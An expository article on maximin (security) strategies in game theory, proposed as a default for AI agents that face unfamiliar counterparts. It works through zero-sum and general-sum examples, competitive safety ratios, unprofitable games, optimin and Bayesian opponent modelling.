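# Maximin Security Strategies as a Default for AI Agents Facing Unknown Counterparts

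## The security level and the choice an agent faces

A maximin strategy, or security strategy, gives an agent the highest expected payoff it can guarantee, whatever the other agents do. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one party, and goes back to a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. An AI agent that trades, competes or works with another developer's program often has to act before it has learned anything about this counterpart. It can settle for the expected payoff that its maximin strategy guarantees, or it can model the counterpart and act on that model.

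Human players face the same choice. On 25 October 2005, 495 people entered a rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto. An entrant who knows nothing about the next opponent can throw rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, and will break even on average whatever the opponent does. But in a knockout of that size, even odds in every match give a player only about a one in 500 chance of taking the title, the same as the average entrant. The winner, a lawyer named Andrew Bergel, claimed to read competitors' minds. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) tell the story in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* as a caution against adopting equilibrium play blindly, and remark that the winners of these championships are never equilibrium players.

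### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs measure utility, which need not be proportional to money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, compare an even chance of two million with a sure 999,999. The gamble is better if the numbers are utilities, because its average is one million, but most people would take the sure sum if the numbers were dollars. Payoffs therefore already reflect an agent's attitude to financial risk, while maximin addresses uncertainty about what other agents will do.

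A pure strategy is a single action, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use a penalty kick to explain why a player would mix. If a kicker always shoots left, the goalkeeper can dive left every time. The kicker can avoid being exploited only by picking each side equally often.

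A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the counterpart. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomize among their actions.

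Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly coincide. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, a couple would rather see a film together than apart but disagree about which one. Seeing the wife's favourite together is worth 2 to her and 1 to her husband, seeing his favourite together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and seeing separate films is worth 0 to both. Seeing either film together is a Nash equilibrium.

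### What an agent can guarantee

Write *u*(*s*, *t*) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy *s* and the counterpart plays *t*. The agent's security level, or maximin value, is

v = max over *s* of ( min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) ).

To apply the formula, the agent first finds, for each of its strategies, including mixed ones, the lowest payoff it could get from any reply by the counterpart. It then chooses the strategy whose lowest payoff is highest.

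A game with two actions for each player is enough to show the calculation. The agent chooses the row, the counterpart chooses the column, and each cell shows the agent's payoff. In the zero-sum version, the counterpart's payoff is the negative of the agent's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Either row on its own guarantees only −1. If the agent instead plays row 1 with probability *p*, it earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 against column 1 and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against column 2. The first expression rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at *p* = 2/5. Both are then 0.2, which is the security level.

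The guarantee applies to the agent's average payoff, not to each round. Against column 2, its payoff is -1 in two rounds out of five and 1 in the other three, on average. The agent does not need to keep its strategy secret. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) points out that the guarantee holds even if each side knows the other's strategy. The counterpart may know that the probability is 2/5, as long as it cannot see the result of the draw before it moves.

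Now take the counterpart's side. If it plays column 1 with probability *q*, row 1 earns the agent 3*q* − 1 and row 2 earns it 1 − 2*q*. The counterpart keeps the larger of these as low as possible by setting *q* = 2/5, and this holds the agent to 0.2. So the agent can guarantee itself 0.2, and the counterpart can make sure that it gets no more. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the two numbers always agree in a finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies:

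max over *s* of min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*) = min over *t* of max over *s* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

The common number is the value of the game. Mixing is essential here because with pure strategies the agent could guarantee itself only −1, and the counterpart could only keep the agent's payoff from exceeding 1. The result was not obvious at the time. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel had suspected that some games have no value even when the players mix.

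Larger games need a systematic method, and linear programming supplies one. A linear program maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The lecture notes *Non-cooperative games* give the version for a payoff table with entries *p*ᵢⱼ, in which the unknowns are the row probabilities *x*ᵢ and a number *v*:

maximise *v*, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*p*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every column *j*, Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1, and every *x*ᵢ ≥ 0.

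Each column adds one constraint, that *v* cannot exceed the agent's payoff against that column. The counterpart's mixed strategies need no further constraints, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its columns and cannot fall below the lowest of them. In the example, the constraints are 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ *v* and −*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ *v*. Adding twice the first to three times the second gives *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 5*v*. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, *v* is at most 1/5, and the mixture (2/5, 3/5) reaches this value.

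The multipliers 2 and 3, scaled to sum to one, give the counterpart's best mixture. This is linear-programming duality, which implies the minimax theorem. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that von Neumann was not yet aware of any link with linear inequalities in 1928, and that his 1944 proof was completely different.

### Strong and weak opponents earn the agent the same

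The next table gives the agent's average payoff per round in the running example, against four different counterparts.

| Counterpart | Always row 1 | Always row 2 | Maximin (2/5, 3/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always column 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Always column 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each column half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Optimal (2/5, 3/5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column is constant because the agent chose *p* to make its average payoff the same whichever column the counterpart plays. Even a skilled opponent cannot lower that average, but the agent also gains nothing extra from one that plays column 1 every time. Against that opponent, row 1 would have earned 2 per round, which is 1.8 more than the agent gets. The problem of opponent modelling is whether the agent can collect some of that difference without exposing itself to exploitation.

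The column is perfectly flat only because an optimal counterpart uses both of its actions. Add a third column that pays the agent 1 in either row. A competent counterpart never touches it, the security level stays at 0.2, and the maximin agent earns 1 whenever somebody blunders into it. Yanovskaya, in *Minimax principle*, states the general rule as a pair of inequalities. With *a*\* and *b*\* for the two sides' optimal strategies and *H* for the first player's payoff,

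*H*(*a*, *b*\*) ≤ *H*(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≤ *H*(*a*\*, *b*).

The left half means that the first player cannot gain by leaving *a*\* against an optimal opponent. The right half means that the first player is never worse off if the opponent leaves *b*\*. Together they make the pair a Nash equilibrium. A maximin agent therefore gains from mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff against *a*\*, but it does not depart from *a*\* to exploit other mistakes.

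### Why fall back on maximin

An agent that knows nothing about its counterpart could also compute a Nash equilibrium and play its part in it. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to playing maximin. In a general-sum game the two can differ, and maximin has three practical advantages, which *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) describes in its defence of the rule.

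Maximin requires an agent to know only its own payoffs. To find a Nash equilibrium, it must also know the counterpart's payoffs, which it often doesn't know when dealing with a stranger. *Minmax and Maxmin*, a set of UBC lecture slides, finds the maximin strategy by replacing the counterpart's payoffs with the negatives of the agent's own and solving the resulting zero-sum game. If the counterpart in the running example were a partner who received exactly what the agent receives, row 1 with column 1 would be a Nash equilibrium worth 2 to each of them, but the agent's security level would still be 0.2 and its maximin strategy still (2/5, 3/5). An agent can therefore use maximin without knowing whether it has met a friend or an enemy, but outside zero-sum games it can give up a much higher payoff by doing so.

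The second advantage is computational, because linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic steps in that method still depended on how many digits the input numbers had. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm without this dependence, which settled one of the main open questions in optimisation. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports both this result and a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which play moves from one situation to another partly by chance and both sides see everything.

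No comparably efficient method is known for finding Nash equilibria in general. Finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes PPAD as a class of problems that are guaranteed to have a solution but have no known efficient method for finding it. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that with three or more players, a game with rational payoffs may have only irrational equilibria, which can be difficult even to write down, and that computing an equilibrium exactly is complete for another class, FIXP. By contrast, a maximin strategy against two counterparts is still the solution of a linear program, with one constraint for each combination of their actions. This is efficient only relative to the size of the payoff table, which for a game like poker is far too large to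 write out.

Third, maximin strategies don't require coordination. A game may have several, and any of them gives a player the full guarantee, whichever one the counterpart picks. A Nash equilibrium gives its payoff only if both players aim for the same equilibrium. If the wife in the film example sets out for her preferred equilibrium and the husband for his, they sit in different cinemas and get 0 each, though each could have secured an expected 2/3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a larger case, with five actions per player and two equilibria with payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5). When the players aim for different equilibria, both get 0. If each picks between the two at random, each averages 1.75, though each had a strategy that guaranteed 2. Players who can talk beforehand or who share a convention would avoid this loss, but strangers may be unable to talk and have no shared convention.

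### Maximin is not minimax, and a default is not a rule

The terms maximin and minimax are used loosely. *Non-cooperative games* calls the row player's security strategy a minimax strategy, which is harmless in a zero-sum game because the two coincide. In general, a maximin strategy maximizes the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, while a minimax strategy minimizes the best payoff open to the other side. Finding a minimax strategy therefore requires knowing the other side's payoffs. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) assigns maximin to a defender and minimax to an attacker, which is a handy way to remember the difference.

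The following game shows how far apart the two can be. Hargreaves Heap and Seven take it from the economist John Harsanyi. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

The row player's maximin strategy plays x with probability 1/4 and guarantees 1.5. Its minimax strategy plays x with probability 4/5, which holds the column player to 1.6 but leaves the row player with only 0.4 if the column player chooses y. An agent that mistook the minimax strategy for the maximin one would lower its own guaranteed payoff by 1.1 while restraining a counterpart that may have meant no harm.

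Always playing maximin is different from starting with it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven study people who apply the rule in every interaction. An agent with maximin as its default plays it until evidence about the counterpart gives it good grounds to do something else. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents of this kind. They gather evidence during play, build a deliberately conservative model of the opponent, and compute a response to that model. Before using the response, they calculate the most it could lose.

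In the running example, an agent that has seen column 1 in all twenty rounds so far has some reason to play row 1 more often than two times in five. If it plays row 1 half the time, it earns an average of 0.5 per round if the pattern holds and 0 if the counterpart switches to column 2. An agent that always follows the fixed rule of two times in five would still earn an average of 0.2 per round after two thousand rounds.

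## What maximin costs when the game is not zero-sum

A maximin agent loses nothing against a competent opponent in a zero-sum game, but it can lose a good deal with a potential partner, as the stag hunt shows. In this game, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first.

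| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who goes for stag with probability *p* gets an average of 3 + *p* if the other hunts stag and 3 − 3*p* if the other hunts hare. The worst case is therefore 3 − 3*p*, which is highest when *p* = 0, so the maximin strategy is to hunt hare every time, with a security level of 3. Two maximin agents get 3 each, although they would get 4 each if both hunted stag, and neither has any reason to harm the other.

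Hare is sometimes the better choice. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *q*, stag earns 4*q* on average, which is more than hare's certain 3 only when *q* is above 3/4. An agent that has never met its partner may have no grounds for that much confidence. But the maximin choice stays the same however large the payoff from a joint stag becomes. If that payoff were 100 to each hunter, stag would earn more on average at any *q* above 3 per cent, and the maximin strategy would still be hare, because only the worst case enters the calculation. A negotiator who always takes the certain no-deal payoff makes the same kind of choice.

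### When the guarantee equals an equilibrium payoff

In other games this caution is free. The following one comes from Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The row player's maximin strategy is to choose top three times in four, which averages 3, its security level, against either column. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and the row player also averages 3. But its equilibrium strategy averages 4 against left and only 2 against right. The maximin strategy therefore gives the row player its equilibrium payoff without the risk of falling to 2.

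*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) asks how often a designer of software agents can expect a maximin strategy to guarantee an agent its equilibrium payoff. An agent that plays its part in an equilibrium relies on the other agents to play theirs, but in a computer network they may crash or behave irrationally. If its maximin strategy guarantees the same payoff, the agent doesn't have to rely on them.

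Tennenholtz proved that this happens in games with two players and two actions each when three conditions hold. No player has a dominated action, meaning one that never does better than the other action and sometimes does worse. A player's two actions always give it different payoffs against any given action by the other player. The agent's maximin strategy is strictly mixed, meaning it uses both actions.

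To see why, let the row player's payoffs be *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. In a mixed equilibrium the column player must choose left with a probability *q* that makes the two rows equally good, since otherwise the row player would not mix:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*, so *q* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

Because neither row dominates the other, *a* − *c* and *d* − *b* have the same sign, and *q* lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applied to the column player's payoffs gives the row player's equilibrium mixture, so the equilibrium exists. Substituting *q* into either side of the equation gives the row player's payoff, (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

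A strictly mixed maximin strategy has to equalise something else. It makes the row player's payoff the same in both columns, with a probability *p* of top such that

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*, so *p* = (*d* − *c*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

The payoff is again (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*). In Aumann's game this is −24 / −8 = 3.

The two strategies differ but give the row player the same payoff because the column player's equilibrium mixture depends only on the row player's payoffs. A hostile column player would use the same mixture to minimize the row player's payoff. In this kind of equilibrium, a self-interested counterpart therefore harms the agent as much as an enemy could.

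This makes the theorem a weaker argument for maximin than it first appears. A game can have other equilibria with far higher payoffs. One of Tennenholtz's applications is leader election, in which two agents vote on which of them will lead a task and get nothing if they disagree. The couple choosing a film face the same problem. The mixed equilibrium gives each of them only 2/3, which each can secure alone, and both would get more by agreeing on either film.

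Tennenholtz also shows that the condition on the maximin strategy matters, with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Right is the worse column for the row player in both rows, so its maximin strategy is to play bottom, which guarantees 50. In the only equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly, the column player chooses left one time in five, and the row player earns 52, 2 more than the guarantee. A maximin agent would also earn 52 against a counterpart that plays the equilibrium, because bottom then averages 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52. The two strategies earn different amounts only when the counterpart does something else. Bottom earns 50 and the equilibrium strategy 45 against a counterpart that always plays right, while they earn 60 and 80 against one that always plays left.

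### What share of an equilibrium payoff an agent can secure

For larger games, Tennenholtz uses the ratio of the equilibrium payoff to the guaranteed payoff instead of asking whether the two are equal. A strategy is *C*-competitive if the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff is at most *C* times what the strategy guarantees, in the limit as the number of other agents grows. A ratio of 1 means the guarantee equals that equilibrium payoff, and a ratio of 2 means the guarantee is half of it.

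The main application is load balancing. Each of *n* agents sends a message along one of two lines. A message on the fast line is worth *X* divided by the number of agents using that line, and a message on the slow line is worth *αX* divided by the number using it, with *α* between 1/2 and 1. In equilibrium, the agents split so that messages on both lines are worth about the same, roughly (1 + *α*)*X*/*n* each.

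The safe strategy is to take the fast line with probability *α*/(1 + *α*) and the slow line with probability 1/(1 + *α*). It may look odd to favour the slow line, but these weights cancel the difference in speed. If a share *β* of the other agents uses the slow line and *n* is large, the agent's expected payoff is about

*αX* / ((1 + *α*)*n*) × (1/*β* + 1/(1 − *β*)).

The agent does worst when the others split evenly between the two lines, because crowding on one leaves the other nearly empty. It then gets 4*αX* / ((1 + *α*)*n*), and its equilibrium payoff is (1 + *α*)² / 4*α* times as large. This ratio peaks at 9/8, when the slow line is half as fast as the other. An agent that knows nothing about the others' routing can therefore secure at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff.

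The formula grows without limit as *α* approaches 0, because the strategy behind it favours a line that hardly works. Tennenholtz therefore takes the fast line every time when *α* is below 1/3, which gives a ratio of at most 1 + *α*. The two formulas are equal at *α* = 1/3, and the ratio never exceeds 4/3 for two lines of any speeds.

With more than two lines, the agent chooses each with a probability inversely proportional to its speed. The ratio is then the average speed multiplied by the average of one over the speed. Tennenholtz calls a network *k*-regular if its average speed is at most *k* times its lowest, and for such a network the ratio is at most *k*. For example, if every line is at least half as fast as the fastest, the ratio is at most 2, however many lines there are.

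The last of these results concerns first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each of *n* bidders privately values the item at an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. In equilibrium, a bidder with value *v* bids (1 − 1/*n*)*v* and expects to gain *v*ⁿ/*n*. The worst case is that every rival bids its full value. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*ⁿ⁻¹ and gains *v* − *b* if it wins, so the expected gain is largest at *b* = (1 − 1/*n*)*v*, the same as the equilibrium bid. This bid guarantees a fraction (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ of the equilibrium gain. The fraction is one half with two bidders and falls towards 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, as more join, so the strategy is *e*-competitive.

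The auction guarantee is weaker than a true security level. It holds only if the agent knows how the rivals' values are distributed and no rival bids above its own value for the item. A rival willing to lose money could bid 1 every time and leave the agent with nothing. The ratios also compare the guarantee with the agent's payoff in its worst equilibrium, which makes the guarantee look better than a comparison with the best equilibrium would. Hare would get a perfect ratio of 1 in the stag hunt, where the agent gets 3 in the worst equilibrium and 4 in the best.

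### The dispute over unprofitable games

Game theorists call a game like Aumann's unprofitable because the players' maximin strategies guarantee them their equilibrium payoffs but do not form an equilibrium. Harsanyi's game, in which maximin and minimax strategies differ, is another example. People who agree on all the mathematics of these games have disagreed for decades about what purpose equilibrium play serves.

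*A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (Harsanyi, 1966) set out to derive a single solution for every game from postulates about rational behaviour and about what rational players may expect of each other. According to *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), one of these postulates is that players should use their maximin strategies in unprofitable games. Aumann took a similar view in 1985, writing that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted in Hargreaves Heap and Seven).

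Sorin (2022) argues in *Value and Equilibrium* that when the column player follows the equilibrium, all of the row player's strategies earn the same payoff, so the maximin strategy is also a best response. It also protects the row player if the column player does something else. Sorin finds no strong argument for the equilibrium strategy in a game played once, and adds that enforcing equilibrium play would require something like a unique best response.

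This defence runs into difficulty when both players accept it. In Aumann's game, the column player's maximin strategy is to play left one time in four. A row player who expects this can play top every time and average 3.5 instead of 3. But a column player who foresees top will play left and earn 6, leaving the row player with 2. So if maximin is the uniquely rational choice and both players know it, each has a reason to abandon it. The equilibrium strategies do not have this problem, but neither player has a positive reason to use them. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, makes the related point that in two-person games that are not zero-sum, players may find strategies with higher payoffs than maximin, but need restraint and cooperation to benefit from them.

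*Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) mainly questions maximin in zero-sum games, where maximin is the standard approach. Many such games unfold in steps, and the usual practice is to convert them into a table of complete plans and solve the table. Aumann and Maschler used examples to question whether players would do well to follow the resulting plan. They are often counted among the defenders of maximin, which is only partly right. Ismail reports that, for unprofitable games, they did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable.

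A small example shows how such a doubt can arise. A coin toss selects table A or table B, and the agent sees which. The counterpart picks column 1 or column 2 without seeing it. In either table, the agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or gamble. In table A, the gamble pays 0 against column 1 and 4 against column 2. In table B, these payoffs are swapped. If the agent plans before the toss to gamble in both tables, its expected payoff is 2 whichever column the counterpart picks, and no plan guarantees more. Once the agent has seen table A, however, the gamble guarantees 0 and the sure payoff guarantees 1. An agent that recomputed its maximin strategy after seeing the table would take the sure payoff in both tables, which would cut its overall guarantee from 2 to 1. A maximin agent therefore has to decide whether to maximize its guarantee for the whole game or for what remains of it.

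Davis replied to the article in *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1974), which takes up this question about sequential zero-sum games. The exchange therefore concerns how to apply maximin over time and does not settle what to do in an unprofitable game.

Experiments with human players give little support to either equilibrium or maximin. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two such games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game, and players did not settle on either as the experiment went on. How well each predicted behaviour depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Morgan and Sefton agreed with critics that equilibrium play is implausible, but rejected the critics' expectation that people would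 play maximin instead.

*Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* reports a later experiment in which each player had two actions and directly chose the probability of playing each. Play was again far from both predictions. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes but make them less often when they would lose more payoff, predicted the average choices well.

These findings are about what people do, while Harsanyi's claim was about what they should do. For an agent playing against people, the findings strengthen the case for maximin because the agent cannot count on its counterpart to follow the equilibrium, and in Aumann's game the maximin strategy still averages 3 whatever the counterpart does. They also suggest that an agent with a better model of human play could earn more than 3.

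### When two cautious players beat the equilibrium

The theorists who defended maximin in unprofitable games were comparing it with an equilibrium that gave the same payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven looked for games in which maximin gives a higher payoff than the equilibrium. This is possible because the security level is only the minimum a player can guarantee. Two maximin players in a general-sum game aren't trying to hurt each other, and both may end up well above that minimum. One of their examples has only two rows and three columns.

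| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

The row player's maximin strategy is to play top with probability 1/3, which guarantees it 2/3. The column player's is to play left, which guarantees it 1. When both play these strategies, each gets 7/3. In the only equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly between its rows and the column player mixes evenly between left and right, which gives the row player 3/2 and the column player 2.

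The cell where each player earns 3 is unstable for ordinary players, because when the row player chooses bottom, the column player can switch to right and earn 4, leaving the row player with 0. In equilibrium, the row player plays top often enough that the column player gains nothing by switching to right, but this lowers both players' payoffs. A maximin column player never plays right, because it might earn 0 by doing so, and the row player benefits.

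The same mechanism works in some standard economic models. In one that Hargreaves Heap and Seven analyse, two sides with equal resources each divide them between weapons and production, and each receives a share of total output equal to its share of the weapons. In equilibrium, each side spends half its resources on weapons and receives output equal to the other half. A maximin player prepares for a rival that spends everything on weapons, and its best choice against such a rival is to spend only about 41 per cent. Two maximin players therefore produce more than they would in equilibrium, and each receives output equal to about 59 per cent of its resources.

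Maximin can also make players too cautious. Hargreaves Heap and Seven consider two firms that choose how much to sell, each up to a fixed capacity. Maximin firms assume the rival will sell its full capacity, so they sell less. If each firm's capacity is between one and two times its output in an unconstrained equilibrium, this restraint keeps prices up and both earn more than in equilibrium. Above twice that output they earn less, and at three times or more they sell nothing.

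Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has only two actions, a pair of maximin strategies never gives both players more than every equilibrium does. Their version of Chicken shows the usual pattern. Two maximin players get 2 each, which is more than the 4/3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium, but the game also has two pure equilibria that give one player 4 and the other 1.

The proof is by contradiction. If a maximin pair did beat every equilibrium, it would give both players strictly more than their security levels, because every equilibrium gives each player at least that much. The row player's strategy must then do better against one column, say left, than against right, where it gets exactly its security level. Likewise, the column player's strategy must do better against one row, say top, than against bottom.

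Since right alone limits the row player's guarantee, top must be a best response to right. Otherwise the row player could raise its guarantee by moving a little probability from top to bottom. By the same argument, left is a best response to bottom.

If top and left form an equilibrium, it pays both players at least as much as the maximin pair. Otherwise, one player prefers to switch. If the row player prefers bottom against left, then bottom and left form an equilibrium, because left is a best response to bottom. The row player earns at least as much there as from the maximin pair. If the column player prefers right against top, then top and right form an equilibrium that pays the column player at least as much as the maximin pair. In every case, some equilibrium pays at least one player as much as the maximin pair or more, which contradicts the assumption.

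This argument no longer holds once one player has a third action. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that when both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, the games in which mutual maximin does better fill a region of positive volume in the space of payoffs, so small changes to the payoffs leave the ranking intact. The games in which an equilibrium does better also fill such a region whenever both players have at least two actions.

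To find out which is more common, they checked every symmetric game with three actions per player in which the payoffs are the ranks 1 to 9, each used once. Counting games that differ only in their action labels as the same leaves 60,480 games. Ranks have no meaningful averages, so the comparison covers only pure strategies. Maximin does well in the following game. The table shows only the row player's ranks because the game is symmetric.

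| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose y, an outcome each ranks 5. The maximin action is z, and two maximin players get 6 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 4 and the equilibrium player gets 3. A counterpart that knows the other player will choose z does best with x, which gives the counterpart 7 and the maximin player 8.

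Such games are rare in the whole collection. The table shows results for the 56,000 games with at least one pure equilibrium and for the 20,160 with exactly one.

| Outcome | At least one pure equilibrium | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin pair better for both players than every pure equilibrium | 1.83% | 3.86% |
| Some pure equilibrium better for both players than the maximin pair | 54.25% | 23.42% |

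Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that neither rule dominates the other. Each sometimes does better, but equilibrium does so far more often. Part of the gap comes from games with several equilibria, where the comparison assumes that the players coordinate on a good one, which strangers may fail to do. Games with exactly one equilibrium avoid this problem, and in them the two rules lead to the same outcome 72.72 per cent of the time. When the outcomes differ, equilibrium still does better about six times as often as maximin. The maximin action is safer, with a guarantee that is strictly higher than the equilibrium action's in 27.28 per cent of these games and never lower. Because the payoffs are ranks, the count does not measure how much a player would gain or lose.

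### Leaving out threats that would hurt the counterpart

Much of the loss from playing maximin comes from guarding against actions that no sensible counterpart would take. Ismail illustrates this with an unprofitable game in which the row player can guarantee 3 and the column player 4. Each player then receives one extra action. Whoever uses it gets 0, and the other player gets slightly less than 0 unless it uses the extra action as well. The old equilibrium survives, because neither player would give up 3 or 4 to get 0, but each player's maximin strategy is now the extra action, which guarantees only 0. An agent's security level can therefore fall sharply because of an option that its counterpart would lose by using.

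Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes a criterion called optimin that leaves such threats out. It supposes that the players have a tacit, non-binding agreement to play a particular pair of strategies. Each player works out the least it could get by keeping to the agreement, counting only the cases in which the other player keeps to it too or makes a switch that would profit the switcher. For an agreement (*s*, *t*), the agent's worst case is

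the lowest value of *u*(*s*, *t*′), where *t*′ is either *t* itself or a strategy that pays the counterpart more than *t* does against *s*.

An agreement satisfies optimin if no other agreement would raise one player's worst case without lowering the other's. Optimin assumes a rule that Ismail words as "Do not harm yourself for the sake of harming others".

In the stag hunt, optimin selects the joint hunt. Switching to hare would reduce a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3, so neither hunter has to guard against the other switching, and the worst case is 4 for both. In a two-player zero-sum game, optimin coincides with maximin because any gain for the counterpart is a loss for the agent.

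Optimin can also select agreements that are not equilibria, as in this game from Ismail. This game is symmetric too, so the table again shows only the row player's payoff.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 210 | 5 |

With pure strategies, every action guarantees 0, so maximin gives no guidance. In the only equilibrium, both players choose C and get 5 each. Optimin selects A for both. Either player could profit by switching to B, but the other would still get 100. Switching to C would hurt the other player, but optimin ignores that threat because the switcher would lose 100. Each player's worst case is therefore 100. Ismail argues that optimin fits experiments in which people cooperate even though equilibrium theory predicts they won't, including the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

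However, optimin lacks much of what makes maximin attractive with a stranger. The agent has to know the counterpart's payoffs to tell which switches would benefit the counterpart, and both sides must have the same agreement in mind. The worst case of 100 also depends on what the counterpart expects. If the counterpart suspects that the agent will break the agreement and play B for 105, its best response is C, which would give it 210 if the agent did play B. If the agent has in fact kept to A, the agent gets 0.

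## Modelling an unfamiliar counterpart and playing a best response

In the stag hunt, stag is the better choice once the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to choose it, even though its worst case is worse. Instead of playing maximin, an agent that can estimate this probability can predict the counterpart's action from whatever evidence it has and play a best response to the prediction. Researchers call this opponent modelling, although the term also covers models of partners. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) explains that the name arose because much of the early work concerned games like chess.

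### The Bayesian case against maximin

In Bayesian decision theory, a rational agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is uncertain about, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied this view to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. They concluded that the distinction between zero-sum and other games then matters much less, while the distinction between single and repeated play matters more, since repetition gives an agent evidence about the other player.

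In the running example, row 1 gives the agent 2 against column 1 and −1 against column 2, while row 2 gives −1 and 1. Row 1 is better whenever the opponent plays column 1 with a probability *q* above 0.4. An agent that believes *q* is 0.7 expects 1.1 from row 1 and only 0.2 from maximin. A Bayesian would say that choosing maximin here ignores what the agent knows about the opponent.

Daniel Ellsberg criticised the worst-case rule in his 1956 article *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist*. He argued that it is often too cautious and suits only someone who has been forced into a game and wants to get out with the smallest possible loss.

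Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were the ones discarding information, because they ignored that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that game theory can help an agent form reasonable expectations even when players fall short of this. In the running example, an agent that knows its opponent is competent should believe that *q* is 0.4, and no response then earns more than maximin. But an agent doesn't know whether a stranger is competent, so Harsanyi's argument gives it little more than a sensible starting belief.

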